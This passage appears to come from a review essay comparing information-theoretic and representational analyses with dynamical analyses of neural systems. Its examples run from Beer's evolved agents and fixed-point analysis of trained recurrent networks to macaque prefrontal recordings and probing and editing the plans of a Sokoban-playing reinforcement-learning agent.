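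Beer and Williams concluded that the information-theoretic and dynamical analyses are complementary. In his talk on this work, Beer calls information theory and dynamical systems theory "distinct mathematical lenses" and thinks the useful question is what sort of explanation each provides. *Counting with Cilia*, a paper on simple forms of cognition, draws the same conclusion from the study and treats the two theories as different languages for describing different properties of one system.

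The informational and dynamical analyses did not depend on each other. To find where the network stored the size of the cue, Beer and Williams needed recordings from many trials and a list of the cue sizes, but not the locations of the attractors. To find the bifurcation, they needed the equations and the sensory input, but no measure of information. Both analyses did rely on a description of the task, since "caught" and "avoided" describe what the whole agent does.

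This counts against the strongest version of the dependency thesis, if finding that a neuron carries information about the cue is enough for a representational description. The redundancy claim holds up better, because someone with the full equations and the frequency of each kind of trial could simulate thousands of trials and calculate every figure in the informational analysis. The analysis therefore predicts nothing that the dynamics could not.

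Beer considered representation an open question. In another talk titled *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, he asked when we should want to say that an internal state represents something. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami had proposed a condition that uses only recorded activity.

### A score for representation

Marstaller and colleagues took up Haugeland's idea that a representation stands in for something the senses do not currently supply. They defined representation as the information that an agent's internal states carry about the environment beyond what its sensors show at that moment. If E is the state of the environment, M the agent's internal state and S the state of its sensors, the score is the conditional mutual information

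R = I(E : M | S)

They also wrote it in an equivalent form:

R = H(E) + H(M) + H(S) − H(E, M, S) − I(S : E) − I(S : M)

The first four terms give the total correlation among the three quantities. The last two subtract the information the sensors share with the environment and with the agent's internal state. For the memory unit, R is 0.53 bits while the sensor is blank and zero while the block is in full view.

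The team excluded the sensors' share so that the score would not count copies of the input. For example, a digital camera's internal state corresponds closely to the scene in front of it, but R is zero because the photo chip completely determines that state.

Marstaller and colleagues tested the score on a variant of Beer's catching task. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a world 20 units high and 20 wide, whose left and right edges join. The agent sits on the bottom row and can move one unit left or right at each step. It should catch small blocks and avoid large ones. It has four upward-looking sensors, with a two-unit gap in the middle. A block can produce eight patterns in them, counting no signal at all, and only three of these reveal its size. The agent also has to work out where the block will land. According to the researchers, no agent can do this without memory,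 because it must compare sensor readings from two or more moments.

Each controller had sixteen nodes: four sensors, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. In one experiment the controllers were neural networks whose wiring and connection strengths could both evolve. In the other they were "Markov brains", in which every node is either on or off and logic gates, here deterministic, set its next state. The team ran evolution 200 times for each type, with a population of 100 for 10,000 generations, and tested every controller on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Each additional block a controller got right increased its expected number of copies by 21 per cent.

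### What the networks scored

Before evolution, in a sample of 100,000 random networks of each type, the distributions of success and of R did not differ between the two types. After 10,000 generations, 18 of the 200 runs with Markov brains had produced a perfect agent. No neural network was perfect, though the best got 77 of the 80 blocks right and the networks were still improving.

R also rose over the generations in both types, and it rose further in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R also tended to be more successful (rank correlation 0.55), but R and success were not significantly correlated among the neural networks (−0.10).

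The result for the neural networks weakens the claim that R measures something an agent needs. Marstaller and colleagues suggested that these networks do not easily form memories, because their units can only add up inputs and pass them through a fixed curve, whereas logic gates can combine inputs in any way. Alternatively, the measurement may have missed some of what the networks stored. Their internal units take any value from −1 to 1, and the team reduced each value to "on" or "off" according to its sign before calculating R. A unit that was at 0.2 after a small block and 0.6 after a large one would count as "on" both times and add nothing to R, although the rest of the network could respond to the difference. The team argued that reducing the values cannot bias R, because the errors cancel. But the errors cancel exactly only when the scale is divided very finely, and the team divided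 it into just two parts.

They also measured R for each of four features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it is moving. In one perfect Markov brain, some nodes carried information mainly about one feature and others about several. Much of the information was spread over groups of nodes, so a pair could carry more about a feature than the two nodes did separately.

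R could also be measured against past states of the environment. The internal states carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and still more about two steps earlier, but less about three steps earlier. The team linked this peak to the task, in which an agent needs at least two steps to tell which way a block is moving and must then act quickly.

### Complete rules that were hard to read

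The perfect Markov brain provides an unusual test of Chemero's redundancy claim, because Marstaller and colleagues had its exact rules. A computer program reduced its wiring to eight logical statements, one for each node that ever changes. One of the shortest is

node 6 is on next if node 4 is off now and either sensor 0 or node 6 is on now

When sensor 0 detects something, node 6 switches on, and its connection to itself keeps it on until node 4 interrupts. It acts as a latch that records a past signal. A reader can see this fairly easily from the rule, without calculating R or drawing a state space.

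The rule for node 10 has five alternatives, one of which depends on five nodes at once, and one of the two motors also serves as an input to other nodes. Eight on-off nodes have 256 joint states, so with eight possible sensor patterns the complete list of transitions would have 2,048 entries. A computer can tabulate that instantly, whereas Beer thought it impossible to characterise the full dynamics of his own agent. The team still called the design "epistemically opaque", meaning that people do not understand it at a fundamental level, and offered R as a way to find representations in such a network.

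R adds nothing to the rules for predicting what this controller will do next, but the people who had the complete rules needed more than those rules to understand it. A dynamicist could fairly reply that a list of transitions is only the raw material for a dynamical analysis, and that nobody had yet looked for the cycles and basins of attraction in this list.

Hintze and Adami later used information measures to guide evolution. In *Information-Theoretic Neuro-Correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, written with Schossau, they rewarded controllers for features of their structure and information processing as well as for success at the task, and found that this could speed up adaptation and improve the final result. This is better evidence that such features matter than a correlation among already evolved networks, but it is still indirect, since an extra reward may help mainly by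 keeping the search from getting stuck. The group compared types of controller again in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018).

### Information that nothing uses

The memory unit still matches the size of the block in 90 per cent of trials after its connection to the motors is cut. Its R score while the sensor is blank remains 0.53 bits, although the agent can no longer act on the unit's state. By Chemero's definition, a state without a consumer is not a representation, so R can be high where there is no representation.

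An echo of the input has the same effect. R is zero for the still camera but above zero for a video camera that keeps the previous frame, although the video camera has not learned anything either. Its stored frame contains information about the world that is missing from the current sensor input, such as where a car is when it has just driven out of the picture.

*Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* provides evidence that this happens in networks. It studied a relational task like Beer and Williams's and measured predictive information, which is roughly how much information a network's state carries about what its sensors will receive next. Networks that had evolved to do the task had about as much of it as random networks that could not do it. This is not very surprising, because a steadily moving object's present position is a good guide to its next one, and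 almost any network that the object disturbs will carry some of that information.

R also does not show which state stands for what. A unit that misclassified the block in 90 per cent of trials would also score 0.53 bits, since an observer could read it the other way round. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations, unlike sensor signals, can misrepresent. But a unit that is on after a small block is in error only if "on" means "large", and that depends on what the motors do when the unit is on.

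A less obvious problem is that R can include information that a unit does not carry by itself. Suppose a sensor detects a flash in half of all trials, whatever the size of the block, and a unit is on when there is a large block without a flash or a small block with one. The unit alone gives no information about size, but the unit and the sensor together determine it exactly, so R is a full bit. Partial information decomposition divides R into what the internal state contributes alone and what it contributes only in combination with the sensors. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* applied this method to trained agents. In one of its tasks, the agent follows a repeating pattern, such as 2, 1, 1, and must rely on memory to work out what comes next when the current value is hidden.

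### Choosing what to look for

Researchers have to choose what goes into E. The block-catching world has 1,600 situations (80 starting conditions with 20 steps each), which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to their four yes-or-no features. They acknowledged that the choice reflected their own view of what was important, though in hindsight they thought it had captured the essentials. None of the four scores is designed to detect, for example, a node that tracks how many steps remain before the block lands.

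One of the four features, whether any sensor is active, is a strange choice for R in any case. The sensors determine it, so its score must be zero when the environment and the sensors are measured at the same moment. The score can be above zero only when the environment is measured earlier than the sensors.

Leaving the choice out and using all 1,600 situations would make R high for any network with enough internal activity, and R would no longer identify any particular content. In a deterministic network that begins every trial in the same state, the starting condition and the step together determine every internal state. Any internal activity that the sensors did not account for would therefore count as information about the environment.

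A dynamical analysis can help in choosing which variables to measure information about. Beer found that his circle-catching agent's behaviour depends on whether the object covers the middle five rays. An investigator who knew this could have measured how much information each neuron carries about whether those rays are covered. Without Beer's analysis, she would probably have measured information about width and shape, and found it spread over the whole network. For size and direction, however, the task itself suggests what to measure.

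### Following the information

Several measures are meant to show where information goes as well as where it is. As a first step, Marstaller and colleagues measured how well the sensors at one step predicted the motors at the next. In Markov brains, this predictability rose at first and then fell over the generations, while the variety of motor activity stayed about the same, so something other than the current input was increasingly guiding the motors. The team took that to be the internal states that R measures. The result shows that the internal states affect the motors, but not that the motors respond to the information about size or direction in particular. The team also mentions that the motors may be reacting to older sensor signals, which would still have to pass through internal nodes.

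A more direct measure is transfer entropy. For a memory unit X and a motor Y it is

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ₊₁ : Xₜ | Yₜ)

which is how much the unit's present state helps to predict the motor's next state, for someone who already knows the motor's present state. With the connection between unit and motor intact, it should be above zero if the motor depends on the unit. Once the connection is cut, it falls to zero unless something else links the two.

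One node often predicts another because something else affects both. If a sensor signal reaches one node after one step and another after two, the first node will predict the second even though neither affects the other. An investigator can allow for this by conditioning on the sensor's history, but that requires more data, and she has to think of doing it. *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, takes a broadly similar approach to evolved agents and studies the whole loop from the world through the agent's sensors and actions and back.

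Tracking also helps with the puzzle of the random networks. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* divided the information among the parts of the agent and its environment and followed it over time. This showed that systems with similar total amounts differed in where the information came from. The total could not distinguish a network that merely reflects a regular environment from one that generates the information internally.

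*Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing* makes the more modest claim that information theory can constrain which algorithms a neural system might be running and what it might represent. On that view, finding no information about size in a node, alone or in combination with other nodes, rules out that the node represents size, but finding some is not enough to show that it does.

Part of that work requires intervening on the agent, as in the knock-out test that Marstaller and colleagues describe. An experimenter forces a node to stay on or off and sees whether the agent catches fewer of the right blocks. They used this test to identify nodes that do nothing. A sharper test, similar to the one imagined for Mirolli's agents, would be to flip a node during a trial with a small block and see whether the agent now avoids the block as though it were large. The experimenter could use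 the scores for size to choose which node to flip, and flipping nodes that carry no information about size would serve as a control.

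## Trained recurrent networks explained through their fixed points

Beer's circle-catching agent had only fourteen neurons, whereas a trained recurrent network may have a thousand units. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed that an investigator can often understand such a network from the few states in which it hardly changes. Their method is the best case for starting with dynamics in trained systems, because it can begin without any hypothesis about what the network's states represent.

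### Finding and classifying the fixed points

The network's equations have the form dx/dt = F(x), where x is the list of all the units' activities. The method has four steps.

1. Search for states where the network hardly changes. Sussillo and Barak defined q(x) = ½|F(x)|², half the square of the speed at which the state is moving, which is zero only at a fixed point. They started a minimising algorithm from many states that the network passes through while doing its task, and kept the places where q came out as zero or very small.
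2. Linearise around each of these states. Close to a fixed point x*, a small displacement δ changes approximately as dδ/dt = F′(x*)δ. Here F′ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each unit's activity affects each unit's rate of change.
3. Classify the fixed points. The linear equation splits any displacement into independent patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. If all of them shrink, the fixed point is an attractor. If some grow and others shrink, it is a saddle.
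4. Read the computation from the arrangement. Start the network just beside each unstable point and see where it goes.

A single unit is enough to try this on:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and u is the input. With no input, the unit is at rest where 2 tanh(x) = x, at 0 and about ±1.92. For one unit, the Jacobian is −1 + 2(1 − tanh² x). At 0 it is +1, so a small displacement grows to 2.7 times its size in one unit of time. At the other two points it is about −0.83, so a small displacement shrinks by more than half in the same time. The unit therefore has two attractors with an unstable point between them.

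Running the unit only forwards would reveal the attractors but never the point at zero. If x starts at 0.5, it rises to 1.92. Minimising q from 0.5 instead leads to 0, because the unit moves more slowly closer to 0. In a large network, running the equations forwards or backwards will not find the saddles, which turned out to matter a good deal.

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) gives the mathematical justification for the second step. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the full dynamics near a fixed point have the same qualitative form as the linear version if every small displacement from that point grows or shrinks. The theorem does not apply where some displacement does neither, as along a continuous line of fixed points, but this has caused little trouble in practice.

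### A network that remembers three bits

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but occasionally gave a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network had to be able to store any of eight combinations of signs.

They ran the search from 600 states and found 26 fixed points:

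| Number of fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | one for each combination of memories |
| 16 | one | saddles between memories |
| 2 | four | no obvious use |

To check what the saddles do, they took the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse got stronger, the network's path came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a slightly stronger pulse sent it over to the new memory. The eight memories lie roughly at the corners of a cube, so one saddle per edge would give 12, but some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Nobody designed this arrangement, and networks that engineers design to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

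The method also worked on a network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. The network's activity followed loops that stayed far from any fixed point, but each loop had a fixed point in the middle, and the linear equation there gave very nearly the right frequency. Sussillo and Barak had chosen simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with harder ones. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) later applied it to networks that judged the sentiment of written reviews.

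### Where the label comes from

When the one-unit memory rests at +1.92, it can be described as representing "the last pulse was positive" because a positive input u pushes x upwards. The fixed points alone do not justify this description. Without input, the equation is unchanged if we swap x for −x, so it does not distinguish the two attractors. If the input were connected with the opposite sign, the unit would have the same fixed points, but +1.92 would mean that the last pulse was negative.

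The same is true of the larger network. Sussillo and Barak set the inputs to zero while searching for its fixed points, so they could find its eight stable states from the search alone, but they had to look at the pulses or the outputs to learn which memory each state held.

Correlating activity with past pulses would have given the same label. Suppose an investigator sends well-spaced pulses of strength 2, each lasting 1.5 units of time, to the single unit and records x before each new pulse. She will find x at +1.92 after every positive pulse and at −1.92 after every negative one. She would hardly need this test for the three-bit network, because training had already given it a working decoder. Each output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, and training adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the three bits. The outputs also feed back into the network, so the signal has the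 kind of consumer Chemero requires.

She could not tell from her records when the label fails. If the unit starts at −1.92 and a positive pulse lasts 1 unit of time instead of 1.5, x reaches only about −0.3 before the pulse ends. It then falls back to the state that stands for a negative pulse, even though the last pulse was positive. A pulse of strength 0.5 cannot switch the memory however long it lasts, because x stops at about −1.1. The threshold is 0.53, the fastest speed at which the unit moves back towards −1.92 from anywhere below zero. As with the governor, she could find these failures by trying weak and short pulses, but the equation gives them all at once.

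The dynamics also limit what a network can store. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) runs the same search, without input, on networks that accumulate evidence, and treats the fixed points as the amounts of evidence that a network can hold in short-term memory. While the evidence is arriving, a decoder might distinguish many more amounts than the network can keep. The fixed points therefore add to the representational description, though a decoder applied some time after the evidence stops would reveal much the same limit.

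### A signal that is present and ignored

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) provide a more demanding test from neuroscience. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, they trained two macaques to watch a patch of moving red and green dots and report either which way most of the dots were moving or whether most were red or green, depending on a contextual cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, and they largely ignored the irrelevant feature. Many neuroscientists believed that the brain does this by filtering the feature out before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms.

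The team recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Because individual neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, context and choice, the team treated the whole population's activity as a point in state space and used regression to find a direction for each of the four variables. This is a form of decoding, which needs no equations for how the activity changes over time.

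It showed that the irrelevant feature had not been filtered out. When the monkey was judging colour, strong motion still moved the activity a long way along the motion axis. It moved the activity further than moderate motion did when the monkey was judging motion, although only the moderate motion had much effect on the monkey's choice.

The axes also hardly changed direction between contexts. This ruled out two further explanations, in which the brain aligns the relevant signal with the choice axis by rotating one or the other. By finding what the population encoded, the team had eliminated three accounts of how the monkeys ignored the irrelevant signal.

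There was also some evidence that the brain used what the team had decoded. The relevant signal went with the monkey's choices, and when it made a mistake on the weakest stimuli, the signal pointed towards the target that it wrongly chose. A signal that is wrong when the animal is wrong is a good candidate for a representation. (The evidence is still correlational, since the team did not change the signal to see whether the choice changed.)

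### How the trained network ignores it

To find a mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. Each unit received a motion input, a colour input and two inputs that signalled the context, and the training specified only the correct answer at the end of each trial. The trained network's activity shared the main features of the monkeys' neural activity, including the strong signal from the irrelevant input. They then searched for the network's fixed points.

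The network had two rows of fixed points, one for each context, and only one row existed at a time. Each row was approximately a line attractor. The network's state could rest almost anywhere along the line, but returned to it after a push in any other direction. Each end had an attractor for one of the two choices. The network added up evidence by moving its state along the line. But a brief pulse of motion input pushed the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts, so the push could not explain why motion affected the choice in one context and not in the other.

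The explanation was in what happened after the pulse, and a system with two variables can show how it works. Let a be the position along the line and b the distance from it:

da/dt = kb

db/dt = −b

As b dies away, it moves a by a total of k times its starting value. A pulse that adds a₀ to a and b₀ to b will therefore eventually move the state a distance a₀ + kb₀ along the line. Suppose that a pulse of motion adds 1 to both variables, that a pulse of colour adds 1 to a and −1 to b, and that the context sets k:

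| | Motion context (k = 1) | Colour context (k = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion pulse | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Colour pulse | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Each pulse initially moves the state by 1 along the line, whatever the context. As the state settles, this movement doubles if the pulse is relevant and is undone if it is not. Mante and colleagues called the direction that corresponds to (1, k) in their network the selection vector. An input has a lasting effect on the state's position along the line only to the extent that it points along this vector, and the irrelevant input is at right angles to it.

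Suppose that both pulses arrive together when a and b are zero. Immediately afterwards, a + b is twice the motion pulse and a − b is twice the colour pulse, in either context. An investigator could therefore decode both features perfectly and still not know k, because k affects only what happens next. In this sense, the dynamics explained something that the representational description could not.

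But the explanation also relies on labels. The team had to know which input carried colour to say that the selection vector is at right angles to the irrelevant input, and they knew this because they had set up the inputs themselves.

### What later work did to the two descriptions

Mante and colleagues found the selection vector in the network and inferred that the monkeys' brains might work in the same way. The match was imperfect, because the motion and colour signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared but persisted in the network. In one monkey, the colour signal was also too ambiguous to rule out early filtering.

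A decade later, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted dynamical models to recordings from monkeys. Two mechanisms fitted the recordings equally well. In one, the dynamics within the prefrontal cortex change with the context, as they do in the trained network. In the other, the context subtly changes the inputs. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, have since studied the question in networks whose connections follow a simplified pattern.

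The findings about the decoded contents have held up better. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a new method and again found that the prefrontal cortex carries irrelevant as well as relevant sensory information. They also found that the way the activity encodes this information changes during a trial, so they revised the description.

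If the priority claim covers the prefrontal cortex, this history counts against it. Investigators described what the population encoded before they had any dynamical account of it, and they could still defend that description when a rival to the first such account emerged. Chemero's definition of representation requires only that a consumer use the signal, and investigators can have evidence that it does without knowing how. This answers the objection that a decoded signal is not yet a representation because nobody knows how the rest of the brain uses it.

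The case is also relevant to Chemero's worry about Mach and atoms, because here the representational finding guided the dynamical research. The team found that irrelevant motion was still present, which gave them a reason to look for a mechanism that acts after the signal has arrived.

### Different geometry, similar dynamics

Neuroscientists often compare a trained network with a brain by their representational geometry, which is how activity patterns for different inputs are arranged in state space. Even if the arrangements match, the network and the brain may do the task in different ways.

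Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this on 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine waves and a version of the context task. The networks differed in architecture (four types), size, activation function and random initialization. To compare geometry, the team found the linear transformations that best aligned two networks' responses to the same inputs, then measured how well the transformed responses correlated. To compare dynamics in the memory task, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with arrows showing the probability of moving from one to another after a small disturbance.

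The networks clustered by architecture and response curve when compared by geometry, but networks with different architectures looked much more alike when compared by their fixed points. The team also found that an untrained network could be closer in geometry to a trained one than two trained networks with different response curves were to each other. Geometric similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks work in the same way.

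The dynamics were not perfectly universal, since the arrangement of fixed points in the context task still varied with the response curve. The method also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the team discarded the memory-task networks with an unusual number, fewer than 10 per cent of the total.

They also had to match fixed points across networks, so they ordered each network's fixed points by its output at each one. In the memory task, this amounts to matching fixed points by what they represent, so the comparison of dynamics used the contents of the states.

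All the memory networks stored the same three bits, but they differed in how the eight patterns were arranged. This is a difference in the form of the representations, not their content, so these results do not show that networks with the same dynamics represent different things.

### A score for dynamics, and a correction

Finding fixed points requires the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis, which needs only recordings. It combines each moment of activity with the moments just before it and fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. It then compares two systems by

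d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over every rotation or reflection C. Tested on 240 three-bit networks, the measure gave distances close to zero and did not separate the architectures, whereas a comparison of their geometry did.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that the measure tests for the wrong kind of match. On their account, two systems compute in the same way if their states can be paired so that, whenever x is paired with h(x), the state that follows x is paired with the state that follows h(x). Such a pairing need not correspond to a rotation. Take a system in which each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.5, and describe it instead by u = x − y and v = y. Each step now turns u into 0.9u + 0.4v and v into 0.5v. This is the same system with its states renamed, but no rotation turns one matrix into the other, so the formula for d gives a nonzero difference.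 Godara and colleagues show that the measure can also rate different systems as alike.

Ostrow and colleagues had mentioned that C could be any invertible matrix if one only wanted to detect a match of this kind. That change would fix the example but not the false matches. Godara and colleagues propose a replacement that considers only alignments that come from pairing off states. It did better in their tests, but they gave it a family of pairings that included the right one, which someone comparing two unfamiliar networks would not have.

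The correction makes the score less reliable as a general test of whether two systems compute in the same way. It affects the result for the memory networks less, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had compared the fixed points of such networks directly.

*InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes another extension, which separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs before comparing it with another system. The two explanations of the prefrontal recordings disagree about the roles of these dynamics and inputs.

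### The same averages from three mechanisms

Ostrow and colleagues also compared three kinds of simulated system that accumulate noisy evidence for one of two choices. The first has two attractors, one for each choice, and its activity tends to move away from the undecided state. The second has a line attractor and holds whatever evidence it has received. The third has a single stable state at zero, so its evidence leaks away. The inputs to the second and third were tuned so that the average path of activity for each choice was indistinguishable from that of the first.

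Comparing the geometry of these averages could not separate the three kinds, but dynamical similarity analysis separated them almost perfectly because it also used the fluctuations in individual trials. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* reports that geometric measures can also distinguish recurrent dynamics if they take account of such fluctuations, so averaging was part of the reason the geometric comparison failed.

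An investigator who had only the averages could decode the favoured choice equally well from all three systems, and "this state stands for evidence in favour of the left" might be a fair description of each. But she could not predict from that description what would happen if the evidence stopped halfway through a trial. Noise aside, the first system would go on to a choice, the second would stay where it was, and the third would drift back to zero. She could learn this by switching off the input and watching, without identifying any fixed points, but she would then be studying how the state changes over time.

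## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans were decoded first

Sussillo and Barak could search a network for fixed points without knowing what its states represented. Researchers studying a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban worked out what its states represented before they explained its dynamics. A team at DeepMind described the network's behaviour in January 2019. Two groups that shared a member then decoded its plans, in papers from July 2024 and April 2025. An account of how the network builds those plans came only in June 2025, and it is still partial.

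### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and solves the level by getting every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. A conventional planning program has a model that predicts what each move will do and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves in that model. Guez and colleagues built neither into their networks, so they call them model-free.

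The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its internal state is a stack of grids that line up with the board. In the version that later researchers analysed, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each of these 32 numbers, taken over the whole board, forms a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. (Each layer also stores a second, closely related set of numbers, called the cell state.) A layer updates each square mostly from the activity at that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Its state carries over to the next move.

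Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, testing whether the agent behaved as one would expect of a planner. It solved 99 per cent of test levels. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, whereas the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. The team also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved their results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent, but did not help a simpler recurrent network.

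The last result is the most suggestive because the board does not change while the agent stands still, so the network must be doing something useful with its own state. But these tests cannot show what it is doing, and a network that had learned an elaborate set of rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

### Two concepts chosen in advance

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started from a guess about what a plan would look like inside such a network. What happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it, so they expected the network to plan square by square rather than with representations of whole boards. They defined two concepts for each square:

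- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both concern the future, so the team could fill in the correct values only after watching the rest of the game.

They trained their own DRC agent and then trained probes on its cell state. For each of the five values, a probe computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers at one square, and it predicts the value with the highest sum. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation of its own. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games with different levels.

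Accuracy would be misleading here because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. If "never" is the right answer for 90 per cent of squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is 90 per cent accurate. The team instead used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five values with equal weight. The F1 score for each value combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of squares with that value that the probe identifies. In this example, the probe that always predicts "never" would have a macro F1 of about 19 out of 100.

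For comparison, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the picture of the board. These did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activity. Adding neighbouring squares to the probes' input helped the board probes considerably but hardly helped the network probes, so the network seems to keep its information about each square at the corresponding position in its activity.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on another DRC agent and tested them on hard levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86 out of 100 and correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Their probe for the agent's directions had an F1 score of 72.

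### Watching plans form

Decoding every square gives a map of arrows, and repeating this at every tick shows how the map develops. Bush and colleagues saw chains of arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends until the two parts meet.

The agent also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The route was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open.

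When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later moves increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks. This may explain the behavior that Guez and colleagues had observed. Early in training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when its plans became easy to decode.

Taufeeque and colleagues used decoded plans to explain why their agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. They suspected that it was gaining time to plan. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan had an F1 score of about 51, compared with 68 at the same stage of games in which the agent was not circling. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, against 0.60 elsewhere. When they made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead of circling, it then followed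 the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 per cent of levels.

The circling illustrates Chemero's worry about losing a guide to new experiments, since nobody would have compared the quality of the network's plans while it circled and while it didn't without first thinking it had plans.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) adds evidence that these agents spread their planning over several moves. It compares Sokoban agents that carry their state from one move to the next with agents that do not, at roughly equal compute. When compute was limited, the best agent with memory used four layers and outscored the best agent without memory, which used eight. The shallower agents with memory seem to plan less before each move and continue planning over the next few.

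### Changing the plan

A decoded plan could still be a by-product, like the memory unit whose connection to the motors was cut, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan. If w is a probe's list of weights for "never" and g is the list of numbers at a square, the probe's score for "never" is w·g. Adding w to g raises that score by w·w, so it should make the network treat the square as one it will never use.

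The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a directional vector at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then took the long route to solve the level. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

| Percentage of successes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
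|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often had a success rate of nearly a third, presumably because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to stop the agent from taking it. A success rate of 56 per cent is therefore less impressive than it would be if random vectors rarely worked.

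Another set of levels avoids this problem. In each, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and the agent had to get past it to reach a second box. Without time to think, the agent pushed the first box straight onto the target, blocked the corridor and failed all 200 levels. When the team wrote a better move into its plan, the agent could solve levels of this kind. Random damage might worsen an agent's route, but it is much less likely to make the agent solve a puzzle.

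### What probes find and what they miss

Taufeeque and colleagues intervened on single moves in ordinary hard levels, and tried four of their probes. They counted how often the agent acted as the edit specified. Because the agent often refused a push that would have jammed a box, they also counted how often at least one of the alternative directions worked:

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked (%) | At least one alternative worked (%) |
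|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

A probe predicted fairly well which box the agent would push next, but changing the activations it read rarely changed which box the agent pushed. Ranked by decoding accuracy alone, this information would have come above the agent's direction and not far below the direction of the boxes.

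However, a failed intervention does not prove that the network ignores the information, because success also depends on how completely the intervention replaces the old plan. The edits changed only one square, and the rest of the network's state still held the old plan. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent in over 90 per cent of their levels using a similar concept, but they edited the whole short route, repeated the edit at every step, and used levels designed to offer an alternative.

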